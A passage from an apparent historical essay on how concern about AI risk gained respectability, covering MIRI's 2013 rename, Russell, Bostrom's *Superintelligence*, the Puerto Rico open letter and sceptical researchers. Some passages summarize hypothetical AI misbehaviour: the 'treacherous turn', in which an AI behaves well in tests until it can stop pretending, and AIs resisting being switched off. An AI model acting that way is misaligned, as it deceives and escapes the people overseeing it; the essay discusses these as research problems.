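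Karnofsky may also have misjudged his earlier motives. The people who first told him about AI risk thought he was rejecting it because it sounded absurd. He agreed that this might have been a factor, "even a major one", but said he had watched for it at the time. He also asked himself whether he had wanted to avoid "low-status people", but it didn't feel that way to him. The documents from 2010 to 2012 confirm the reasons he gave at the time, but can't show whether he had others.

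### What the delay may have cost

Open Philanthropy first funded work on AI risk in 2015, when it contributed to a call for research proposals from the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk had recently given $10 million. It then commissioned Daniel Dewey, another former member of Bostrom's institute, to survey the field. That year Karnofsky changed his mind about how soon AI might transform the world, and in 2016 he called reducing AI risk an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

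Karnofsky's opinion could matter this much because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few people, including him, great influence over its choice of causes. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he described philanthropy as driven by a large number of judgement calls.

Karnofsky first heard the argument eight years before the first grant, but his misreading of the experts can't explain the whole delay. Until 2011 GiveWell looked for charities with proven, cost-effective programmes, and no work on AI risk could have qualified. In September 2011 it announced GiveWell Labs, which could consider more speculative causes. If Karnofsky had then held the views he reached in early 2015, the grants might have started three or four years sooner.

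Muehlhauser estimated in 2012 that a team to work on friendly AI would need at least a few million dollars a year. That was more than the institute's total spending that year. Funding such a team for three years might have cost about $10 million, roughly what Musk gave in 2015. The money was probably available, since Cari Tuna commented on a draft of the 2012 critique. She and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, later supplied most of Open Philanthropy's funds.

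Yet earlier money might not have achieved much. In February 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding. By Muehlhauser's account, they also needed exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and there were few. Open Philanthropy could have offered grants to university researchers instead, as it did in 2015. That might have made the subject respectable sooner, or it might have attracted few applicants while most researchers were uninterested or wary.

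The critique doesn't seem to have ruined the institute. Even excluding asset sales, its revenue rose by more than a third in 2012, though it might have risen further if Karnofsky hadn't told donors to hold back. He later credited MIRI with correcting some of the faults he had criticized and listed this among the lesser reasons for his change of mind.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, AI safety grew from the hobbyhorse of "a few weird transhumanists" into a medium-sized, respectable field that was "flush with cash", thanks to donors such as Musk and Moskovitz. In 2015 Karnofsky had worried that he was too late to be useful, because whatever had convinced him might also have convinced other donors, and the cause might have stopped being neglected just as he came to believe in it.

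## The 2013 change of name and other moves away from the singularity

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser argued for reforming the Singularity Institute rather than replacing it. By April 2013 it had given up its annual conference, its training in rational thinking and its name. The immediate cause was a sale, but some of its staff and supporters also wanted to escape the stigma of the word "singularity", and an outsider could reasonably conclude that this was the institute's motive.

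### The sale and the new name

The institute first moved its training into a new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality. Timelines dates the center's name to May 8, 2012, three days before Karnofsky published his critique. By 2013 the center had its own finances, and some of the institute's donors had moved to it.

The institute next sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, which Ray Kurzweil had helped to found and which taught business leaders about fast-moving technologies. According to the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the university offered to buy the Summit, and talks began in mid-2012. When Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on December 6, it said it was also acquiring the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org, but it didn't disclose the price. The institute's tax filings on ProPublica show $366,000 from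 asset sales in 2013, on top of the $332,000 in 2012. They don't show what it sold, and some of the 2013 sum may have come from donated cryptocurrency.

In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that after twelve years of mostly building a movement, it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". The media director left in January 2013, and the *March Newsletter* attributed the departure to the sale and a new communications strategy. On January 30, the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It launched a new website in February, and in April it published a plan to do less outreach and more mathematics.

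### Whether it was escaping a stigma

The best evidence for this motive is a LessWrong post of June 19, 2012, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012), in which someone at the institute described sending its summary of its views to an AI researcher, a possible supporter, and asking whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity", apparently read no further, and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, which the summary didn't mention. A friend in Britain avoided the word when discussing AI risk because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental". The post suggested that the institute should perhaps drop the name if it was keeping away the people the institute most wanted to reach.

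Some supporters agreed. One knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. Others pointed out that the name also attracted people, some of them clever, who were comfortable with strange ideas about the far future. One asked whether there was rigorous evidence for such an expensive change or only anecdotes. Another wondered whether the academic would have been more impressed after reading further. One thought the institute's associates were the real problem, because two of its listed advisors seemed to be building general AI while the institute warned that doing so without proof of safety was dangerous.

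These stories support part of the stigma claim, because a researcher rejected an argument he hadn't read. But he rejected it because he mistook it for Kurzweil's, not because he objected to cryonics or immortality. The institute's connection with Kurzweil was looser than outsiders could have known. He appeared on its list of board members from about 2007 to 2010. In the comments on *The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 post by the supporter Joshua Fox, someone who had looked at the minutes reported that for most of that time Kurzweil hadn't known he was on the board.

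The institute was also in no hurry to drop the word. In its June post, it said it would almost certainly keep its name for at least another year. In the same two weeks, according to Timelines, it moved its website to singularity.org. MIRI later wrote that it would have kept running the Summit if the university hadn't bought it. Most likely, the stigma made the staff willing to give up the name, and the university's offer determined when they did. Without the offer, they would probably have kept it for another year or more.

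In its announcement, MIRI gave only the second half of this story. It said it had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the university, and had then done market research on new names. Researchers told it they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". This may have been a polite way of describing the stigma, but the complaint applies just as well to "Center for AI Safety", a favourite in the June discussion. (A separate organization took that name in 2022.) A researcher who thinks the danger is unproven may not want to work under a name that assumes it, whatever he thinks of transhumanists. MIRI didn't say how many researchers it had asked.

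### Why "machine intelligence"

MIRI praised its new name for being general and easy to spell, but didn't explain why it preferred "machine intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Fox's explanation was that "artificial intelligence" had been taboo in the software industry since the early 1990s, when the field's promises had failed and interest collapsed. He had worked for a software company whose founder had a doctorate in computer science, and nobody there used the phrase even among themselves. "Machine intelligence" was rare enough to have no such history, so the institute had "managed to ditch two taboo words at once".

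This was a supporter's guess, and the readers who discussed names in June had disagreed about both terms. One warned that serious people in the field disdained the science-fiction sense of "artificial intelligence". Another thought "machine" would remind people of robots. A third liked it because "machine learning" had made what was essentially statistics sound exciting. The old name had the further disadvantage of seeming to endorse AI. One reader joked that the institute had been for AI before it was against it, because its full name had been the Singularity Institute *for* Artificial Intelligence.

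If Fox was right about the taboo, the later history of the phrase "artificial intelligence" is good evidence for the capability claim. The phrase recovered because the systems improved, without anyone finding a better word for them, and companies now boast of their artificial intelligence.

### Whether it worked

The table compares the last year under the old name with the first two under the new one. The financial figures come from ProPublica, and the rest comes from the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* and its *2014 review* (2015).

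| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $1,006,000 | $1,329,000 | $1,238,000 |
| Expenses | $1,314,000 | $702,000 | $948,000 |
| Research workshops | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Technical papers and reports | About 3 in all since 2000 | 10 | 14 |

Research output rose most. MIRI thought it had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all its previous years, although seven of the ten papers were short reports from a single workshop. But the staff had switched from organizing conferences to organizing research, which would have produced more papers even without the change of name. The first of the new workshops, with four participants, took place in November 2012, before the name changed.

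MIRI's choice of mathematics probably did more than its new name to get round the stigma. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) explained that its work on forecasting and strategy rested on assumptions many academics didn't share. But a mathematician could take up a clearly stated problem without caring whether it mattered to humanity. One such problem was how an AI that rewrites itself could trust its successor. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the AI needs to know that whatever those rules prove is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove this about itself. When MIRI posted a draft of a related result, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, commented within hours.

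MIRI left most of the public persuasion to groups at Oxford and Cambridge, whose "elite university prestige" it admitted it couldn't match. This was a concession to the stigma claim, or at least to the view that how people receive an argument depends on who makes it.

The new approach reached young researchers more than established ones. Almost all of the 35 people who attended the 2013 workshops were under 30, and although 15 had doctorates, only three held university posts at the level of assistant professor or higher. About half of the 23 who came through the public application form had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. When Muehlhauser approached the leading researchers he most wanted, perhaps their most common complaint was that MIRI's work wasn't formal enough or was too hard to follow, which changing the name couldn't fix.

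The old name hadn't kept the institute out of every AI laboratory either. IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, invited its staff to a talk by visitors from the "Singularity Institute", probably in December 2012, and the invitation advertised the Summit's thousand or so attendees. But IDSIA was a sympathetic host, since Jürgen Schmidhuber worked there and spoke openly about superhuman AI.

In the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser reported that donations had grown by about 75% in the year to early 2014. But $525,000 of that was a single gift of cryptocurrency from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and without it the growth would have been around 16%. Muehlhauser also warned that the years were hard to compare, because some people had previously bought Summit tickets instead of donating, and others had been paying for the rationality training.

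A year after the change of name, MIRI's donors still came from the same places as before. In its survey of larger donors, 21 of the 35 or so who replied had first come across MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts. MIRI had received no grants, and found it "very difficult" to win donors who hadn't already spent time around effective altruism, the rationalists or ideas about existential risk. A respectable name hadn't yet brought in donors whom the old one might have put off. This is better evidence for the carrier claim, since MIRI still depended on the communities that had grown up around its founder.

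Several other things changed at the same time as the name. The operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013) describes a larger office near the Berkeley campus, easier visas for foreign staff and a working payroll system. Muehlhauser recalled that in mid-2012 one simple task could require four documents that didn't exist. Monthly visits to the website nearly doubled, from about 14,800 to 28,600, but MIRI had a new website as well as a new name. The newsletter's readership grew by only a tenth.

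In 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned about AI in the press. MIRI acknowledged that attention to its concerns had grown enormously that year "due mostly to the efforts of others", while its own outreach shrank. This makes the effect of the new name very hard to isolate. The name may have helped persuade a professor who ignored the institute in 2011 and took an interest in 2015, but she may also have read Bostrom, seen what deep learning could do, or found a MIRI paper in her own field. The attention didn't immediately bring in more money. Contributions to MIRI fell slightly in 2014 and didn't pass $2 million until 2016.

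The new name was in use without the new attention only for roughly the year from February 1, 2013. The results from that year rule out a large, immediate effect on senior academics or on new kinds of donor. They can't rule out a slow effect, since a reputation that took twelve years to form wouldn't disappear in a single year.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

MIRI kept the term "Friendly AI" for longer than "singularity", though its supporters had doubts about both terms. In the 2012 discussion of names, several asked to leave "Friendly" out. It was a technical term, but newcomers would take it in its everyday sense. One reader feared they would imagine "making androids to be friends with people".

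The word "safety" also had critics. It reminded one reader of parents telling children to fasten their seat belts. Another asked who would want to associate with people worried about the safety of something that didn't exist yet. The second objection was to the state of AI in 2012, so no change of wording could have answered it.

In its reviews of 2013, MIRI called its subject both Friendly AI and "superintelligence control". By the end of 2014 it had a research agenda called "Aligning superintelligence with human interests". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had joined MIRI that April, later wrote that a 2014 paper of theirs introduced the term "AI alignment problem". The term meant the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and it replaced their own "Friendly AI problem" and other people's "control problem". The paper was about whether an AI would let people correct it or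 switch it off. They presented it in January 2015 at a workshop of the AAAI, whose panel had once planned to reassure the public. When the research agenda appeared in a Springer book in 2017, its title had "machine intelligence" instead of "superintelligence", although the book was called *The Technological Singularity*.

MIRI didn't explain in these reviews why it had changed its terms, but Muehlhauser came close in the review of 2013's research. He had found related academic work on every open problem Yudkowsky had described. For example, Yudkowsky wanted to know how to stop an AI from acting independently before people could trust it. Researchers, including Milind Tambe, who later sat on the AAAI panel, had been studying something similar for a decade under the name "adjustable autonomy". Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI could present its problems "in ways palatable to academia", often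 without mentioning Friendly AI. He was plainly trying to overcome academics' resistance, and he thought unfamiliar language was part of the cause.

But he also thought that people who treated the problems as ordinary mathematics could work all day on something close to what MIRI needed and produce nothing useful to it. The researchers who had contributed most were those who kept the danger in mind.

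"AI safety" has a similar drawback because it covers so much. A reader pointed out in 2012 that a centre for AI safety might work on self-driving cars. The 2015 open letter on AI research used the even milder phrase "robust and beneficial". Researchers could join in under such terms without accepting that AI might escape human control, so the field's growth makes the original worry look more widespread than it was. But the new vocabulary also let outsiders credit MIRI in language their colleagues would accept. When Open Philanthropy explained a grant, it described MIRI as "among the first to articulate the value alignment problem in great detail".

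### MIRI's return to public warnings

In 2023, ten years after deciding to leave public persuasion to others, MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication. It announced the change in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, and now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems much better. One reader called this "rational, timely, humble", but wondered whether people MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment would be good at campaigning.

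Soares is one such person. He studied textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses so that he could attend a workshop in 2013, and ran the organization from 2015 to 2023. In 2025 he told *The Atlantic* that he was working more on public awareness than on research because AI was advancing too quickly for adequate safeguards. Progress in AI had therefore changed MIRI's tactics as well as its audience. In 2013 it had looked for mathematicians who would work on its problems whether or not they believed in the danger, but a campaign to stop the most advanced AI research needs people who do believe in it.

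That September, Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that using anything like current techniques to build an AI far more capable than people would very likely lead to human extinction. The title was highly "partisan", and the book reached *The New York Times* bestseller list.

Its sales are evidence that, at least by 2025, AI risk didn't need mild language to reach the public. They don't show that blunt language would have worked in 2013, when few people had used a capable AI system and most researchers thought human-level AI was far away. Sales also don't measure agreement, and a title that attracts book buyers can still put off professors.

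MIRI also had enough money to be blunt. It received $25.6 million in 2021, including a large gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum. In 2024 it took in only $1.5 million and spent $6.5 million, according to ProPublica, but *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) estimated that it still had enough for about two more years. In 2013 it had needed to win over researchers and donors to grow, but now it could pay from its savings for a campaign that some of them might dislike.

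## Superintelligence, Stuart Russell and the Puerto Rico conference, 2013 to 2016

In 2013 MIRI left public persuasion to others. Within two years the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the head of Tesla, Elon Musk, had all made much the same argument that the Singularity Institute had been making since the early 2000s. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the stigma claim, because the speakers and the wording changed more than the argument did. But AI was also improving quickly, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new speakers and wording from the effect of that progress.

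| Date | Event | Who spoke | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Panel at an AI conference in Beijing | Stuart Russell and four others | AI researchers |
| April 2014 | Newspaper article | Stephen Hawking, Russell and two other physicists | The public |
| Summer 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | Educated readers, donors, company founders |
| 2014–2015 | Endorsements of the book | Elon Musk, Bill Gates | The public and the technology industry |
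| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference, open letter, Musk's $10 million | AI researchers, with Bostrom and Yudkowsky | AI researchers |
| June 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Six machine-learning researchers | Machine-learning researchers |

### How Russell came to the problem

Russell had thought about the consequences of success in AI before the Singularity Institute existed. The first edition of his textbook, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" He told Quanta Magazine in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that he wrote it because people in AI didn't seem to be giving the question much thought, probably because success was too far away. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most of his colleagues weren't interested in the long-term effects of major advances, according to GiveWell's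 *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

De Quetteville's *Will AI rule the world?* describes how Russell found a new approach in the early 2010s while riding the Paris Metro and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It occurred to him that the purpose of AI must be to improve the quality of human experience, but that an AI doesn't know what that is. He later built a research programme on this idea.

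Russell made his first prominent public statement about AI risk in August 2013, at the main international AI conference. In *The Future of AI*, his slides for a panel he had organized, he told his colleagues that progress was accelerating and repeated his question from 1994. He quoted I. J. Good on the last invention people need ever make, but left out Good's condition that the machine be docile. He added that success would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last event".

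The journal *Artificial Intelligence* paid for the panel. The speakers included Henry Kautz, a former president of the AAAI, and Anders Sandberg, a former Extropian who worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Bryson, a panellist, recalls in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013) an "intense but cordial" discussion, partly about whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. Several of the speakers had expected people to go sightseeing, since it was Friday afternoon and no contributed talks remained, but the hall was fuller than for many of the conference's main lectures. So before Bostrom's book and Hawking's article appeared, AI researchers would come to hear about the danger when one of their own leaders invited them, even with a former Extropian among the speakers.

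Six months later GiveWell asked Russell why so few researchers worked on the problem. Its notes give several reasons:

- For years, the idea had belonged to science fiction and to a "fringe part of the AI community" that usually lacked strong technical credentials.
- Researchers sometimes took warnings as an attack on their field by people who feared technology.
- Most of them were busy with problems that would matter sooner.
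- The field was fragmented and had no single international body to set guidelines.

He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the danger. Only the first reason is close to the stigma claim, and he described the fringe as lacking credentials, not as transhumanist. He also told GiveWell that the case for putting the subject off was weaker than five or ten years earlier, because progress had sped up in many areas of AI.

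### What Russell owed to earlier writers

Russell's worry was his own, but much of the developed argument came from others. In February 2014, some months before *Superintelligence* came out, he was already using Bostrom's example of a machine that makes paperclips. In an online essay that autumn, he complained that critics kept answering bad arguments. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reports that he contrasted these with the more substantial arguments of Steve Omohundro and others. (Russell advised CSER, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.) Omohundro had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2007, and both men were advisers to MIRI by the time it published *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*.

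Russell told Quanta Magazine that "the community" had refined its arguments over the past few years, and that the most convincing one concerned value alignment, the problem that someone could build a machine extremely good at pursuing a goal that isn't quite what people want. Norbert Wiener had made this point in 1960, so Russell could have found it without any singularitarian's help, but he used Bostrom's paperclip example when he explained it in 2015.

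Russell added a way to work on the problem with the field's own methods. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes behaviour and infers the score that the behaviour is meant to raise, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is given the score and finds behaviour that raises it. A household robot that watches its owner get out of bed, grind some brown beans in a noisy machine and then look happy should infer that its owner values coffee in the morning. Russell had helped to develop this technique around 2000, long before he proposed it as a way to teach machines human values.

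Russell would probably have said something about AI risk even if the Singularity Institute had never existed. He was already considering the question in 1994, and he had the standing to raise it and a relevant technique of his own. This is the best evidence against a strong form of the carrier claim, in which nobody else would have voiced the concern by the 2010s.

However, Russell had tried without success to interest his colleagues in AI risk in the 1990s, before there were any institutes to help him. From 2013 he could draw on arguments that other people had spent a decade refining, and on organizations that existed to promote them. Jaan Tallinn had helped to found two of these, CSER and the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Puerto Rico conference. Without such help, Russell might have remained a distinguished man with an unusual worry, as Wiener had been, although unlike Wiener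 he would have had a research problem to offer.

### The article with Hawking

In April 2014 Russell reached a much larger audience with *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article he wrote with Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Its title referred to a new film starring Johnny Depp. The four scientists warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They wrote that AI's short-term effect depends on who controls it, and its long-term effect on whether anyone can. If a superior alien civilization sent a message saying that it would arrive in a few decades, they argued, hardly anyone would reply "call us when you get here", yet they thought humanity was doing more or less that about AI.

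The article is a useful comparison because the four used the old vocabulary. They credited Good with the idea of machines that repeatedly improve their own design, used Vernor Vinge's word "singularity" for the result, and named MIRI as one of four non-profit institutes doing serious research on the problem. A Nobel laureate and the world's best-known physicist were therefore using the word in a national newspaper fifteen months after MIRI had announced that it was giving it up.

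The word, then, wasn't much of an obstacle with the public when Hawking used it, but this could show the effect of his fame more than the absence of stigma. *The Independent* named Hawking alone in the headline, although Russell was the only one of the four who worked on AI. An unknown computer scientist with no transhumanist connections would have struggled to get the same space.

These speakers had ties to the older circle. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all on CSER's advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted when the article appeared. Tallinn and his co-founders had recruited eminent people to a cause that he had learned about from Yudkowsky, so the older circle helped bring about the change of speakers.

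### What was new in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book appeared that summer from Oxford University Press, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its central argument has five steps, most of which the institute or its friends had already published:

1. **Machines could pass human intelligence and then improve quickly.** This was Good's idea, and Yudkowsky had defended it against Robin Hanson in 2008. Bostrom added a careful survey of how fast the change might be and of other routes to superintelligence, such as copying a human brain into a computer.
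2. **Intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it.** Yudkowsky had reached this conclusion by 2003. Bostrom called it the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
3. **Many different goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour.** A machine that wants to win a game or make paperclips will do better if it gathers resources and stops people from switching it off. Omohundro had published this argument in 2008.
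4. **Good behaviour in tests proves little.** A weak machine with bad goals would gain by behaving well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Bostrom named this the "treacherous turn".
5. **People therefore need to solve the control problem before they build such a machine.** The institute had long said so. Bostrom compared many possible methods, including Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more.

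The first step shows what his treatment added. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the machine does most of the work on itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the growth in effort, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. Part of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson can be restated as one about recalcitrance. The formula doesn't settle it, since nobody knows how recalcitrance will behave, but a sceptic can use it to see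 what to dispute.

Khatchadourian didn't consider the book deeply original, and thought Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas". This seems right about the main argument, although stating an argument clearly is a substantive contribution, because it lets critics find the weak points. Bostrom's tone was also more cautious than Yudkowsky's. He wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

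Bostrom didn't tone down the content of *Superintelligence*. He discussed trillions of digital minds and asked what would follow if someone could show that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455. He was an Oxford professor writing at length about subjects that had made Yudkowsky sound eccentric, and the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit received his book as an important work. Its reception is therefore better evidence about the effect of changing the speaker and manner than about changing the subject matter.

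Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he compared developing it to summoning a demon. Gates also recommended the book, and asked how people could fail to see what a huge challenge this was. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) credited the book with heavily informing the comments of both Musk and Hawking, but it can't fully explain Hawking's, because his article came out before the book. The same post complained that some critics in an online debate about the book probably hadn't had time to read it. Bostrom had a wide audience because of his credentials, but his opponents still didn't necessarily answer his argument.

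### Bostrom's transhumanist past

Bostrom, the new spokesman, came from the same milieu as the old one. He joined the Extropians' discussion group in 1996, as a graduate student in London, and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association soon afterwards. His first paper on superintelligence, in the 1990s, reached mainly other transhumanists. A friend from those years told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of his "understandable desire to live forever".

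Bostrom hadn't given any of this up. When Khatchadourian followed him to a meeting at the Royal Society in 2015, Bostrom was wearing an ankle band with contact details for Alcor, the cryonics organization. He was a paying member, and two of his colleagues had signed up when he did. "My background is transhumanism," he reminded Khatchadourian, and described its character as "gung-ho techno-cheerleading".

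Even so, some transhumanists thought Bostrom had moved away from them. A commentator for IEET, a think tank he had helped found, called his idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". A movement that welcomed radical change might well be uneasy about a member who dwelt on how that change could go wrong.

This history counts against the version of the stigma claim that blames transhumanism itself. Bostrom's beliefs were public, and the *New Yorker* described them in detail, yet he lectured at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington. His example suggests that audiences would overlook cryonics in a speaker with an Oxford post and a careful manner. Yudkowsky had neither, so his transhumanism may have done him less harm than his lack of credentials. Bostrom was still careful with researchers. At the Royal Society he began by assuring them that it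 would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity, and he avoided talking about existential risk.

### The conference and the letter

In January 2015 Tegmark hosted a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for people he said were not usually in the same room, including AI researchers, legal scholars and the small group already working on AI safety. Somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that people were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom's session began.

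The meeting produced an open letter, which Russell drafted and was the first to sign. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, the more than 70 early signatories included Tom Dietterich, by then president of the AAAI; Eric Horvitz, who had set up its panel in 2008; Russell's co-author Peter Norvig; and all three founders of DeepMind. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser also signed, and thousands of others soon did too. In his *February 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser pointed out to MIRI's supporters that the letter cited several of the institute's papers.

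The letter's wording explains how such different people could sign it. The signatories recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and wrote, "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Few engineers would disagree with that. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the published version of the research agenda that accompanied the letter, began with "unprecedented benefits" and called the dangers "potential pitfalls". It listed research on jobs, legal liability and checking that software works as intended, and included the control of superintelligent machines among the longer-term topics.

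Signing therefore didn't commit anyone to thinking that AI might cause human extinction. Dietterich signed, for example, although he still thought more ordinary failures were the realistic danger. The letter also asked for much that the AAAI panel had already recommended in 2009, such as better ways of verifying what a complex system will do. The clearest difference is that the panel had also wanted to reassure the public, which the 2015 letter left out. The profession's stated position had changed less than the signatures of both Dietterich and Yudkowsky would suggest.

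Most researchers interested in the effects of their work cared about privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars, and Bostrom feared that these subjects would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term". He also thought it might be useful to make the long-term danger part of a larger set of problems. Far fewer people would have signed a narrower letter, and it isn't obvious that such a letter would have been better for his cause.

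Within days Musk gave $10 million for the kind of research the letter described, and the Future of Life Institute distributed it. About 300 research groups had applied by the end of March. The applications show that by 2015 hundreds of groups weren't too embarrassed to attach their names to the subject when funding was available. They are weak evidence that the applicants believed AI was a risk, since scientists will often describe their existing work in whatever terms a funder likes. Karnofsky also contributed to this round of grants.

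### Turning the worry into research problems

Russell had told GiveWell that the field lacked a technical framework, and in 2016 researchers started to provide parts of one. That summer Open Philanthropy awarded him $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (MIRI 2016).

Earlier writers had explained why a machine with a fixed goal would resist being turned off. In one of the centre's first results, Russell's group showed that a machine trying to satisfy its owner, but unsure what the owner wants, can have a reason to allow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and the owner stops it only when it would be harmful, the expected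 value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does best by letting the owner switch it off.

The result depends on its assumptions. A machine that is certain what its owner wants gains nothing by waiting, and if the owner sometimes makes mistakes, it may do better to ignore the switch. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* mentions the further difficulty of choosing which human preferences the machine should consider possible. If the range is too narrow, the machine can never learn what people actually prefer, and if it includes everything, the machine can't generalize from what it sees. These are ordinary research questions that a student could write a thesis on without having an opinion about the singularity.

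"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three colleagues posted in June 2016, went further in this direction. They used the example of a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or close its eyes to avoid seeing any mess. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or apply habits learned on a factory floor in an office where they're dangerous. Its owner also can't check everything it does. The six wrote that people could discuss such accidents productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

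This was a deliberate change of wording, and it suited machine-learning researchers because they could study each problem on systems they already had. But the writers knew about the older version. Amodei had been on Karnofsky's first call with Tallinn in 2011, Olah had spoken at the 2012 Singularity Summit, and Steinhardt had taken part in GiveWell's conversation with Russell. The paper is therefore evidence for both claims, because people who had been in touch with the singularitarians' circle brought the problem into machine learning, and they thought it would be better received there without the language of superintelligence.

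### Researchers who weren't persuaded

Many leading researchers continued to dismiss the danger. Andrew Ng, who had helped Russell develop inverse reinforcement learning, compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell later replied that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early". The Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier thought the whole debate was really about religion, much as Horvitz had in 2009.

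In 2016, the Stanford programme that grew out of Horvitz's panel issued a report saying that a race of superhuman robots was probably not "even possible". Russell found this astonishing, because AI researchers had always said they were trying to build such machines. He saw no argument for the claim in the report and attributed it to "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against attack. The claim is a good candidate for boundary work, and unlike the panel's caution in 2009, it came during a period of rapid progress.

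David Krueger, who had gone into machine learning to be part of the deep-learning revolution, recalls that by about 2016 other researchers had mostly stopped mocking him for taking the danger of AI seriously. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say it sounded cool and then describe their own work. He has called this "being treated like I'm in a cult", because they seemed to be politely changing the subject to avoid hearing his beliefs.

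Krueger was looking back after about a decade and had a side in the argument, so he may have read too much into small talk. People at conferences often show little interest in each other's topics. But he also recalled that Russell's standing didn't count for much among the deep-learning researchers he knew, because they saw Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches their own methods were replacing. A professor who impressed journalists, donors and the AAAI could still seem like an outsider to the people building the most capable systems.

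### Whether deep learning did the work

The rival explanation for the change of mood is that AI had started to work. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2013 DeepMind showed that one program could learn to play several Atari games from the screen and the score alone. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that computers would need another cycle of basic research before they could describe the content of an image, and he expected that cycle to last at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top".

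Such surprises affected people who had no connection with Bostrom. Tom Mitchell, a member of the 2009 panel, told Khatchadourian that 25 years earlier he had felt there were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew, but that he no longer felt this. Bart Selman also said that progress in machine perception was the main reason his colleagues had changed their minds.

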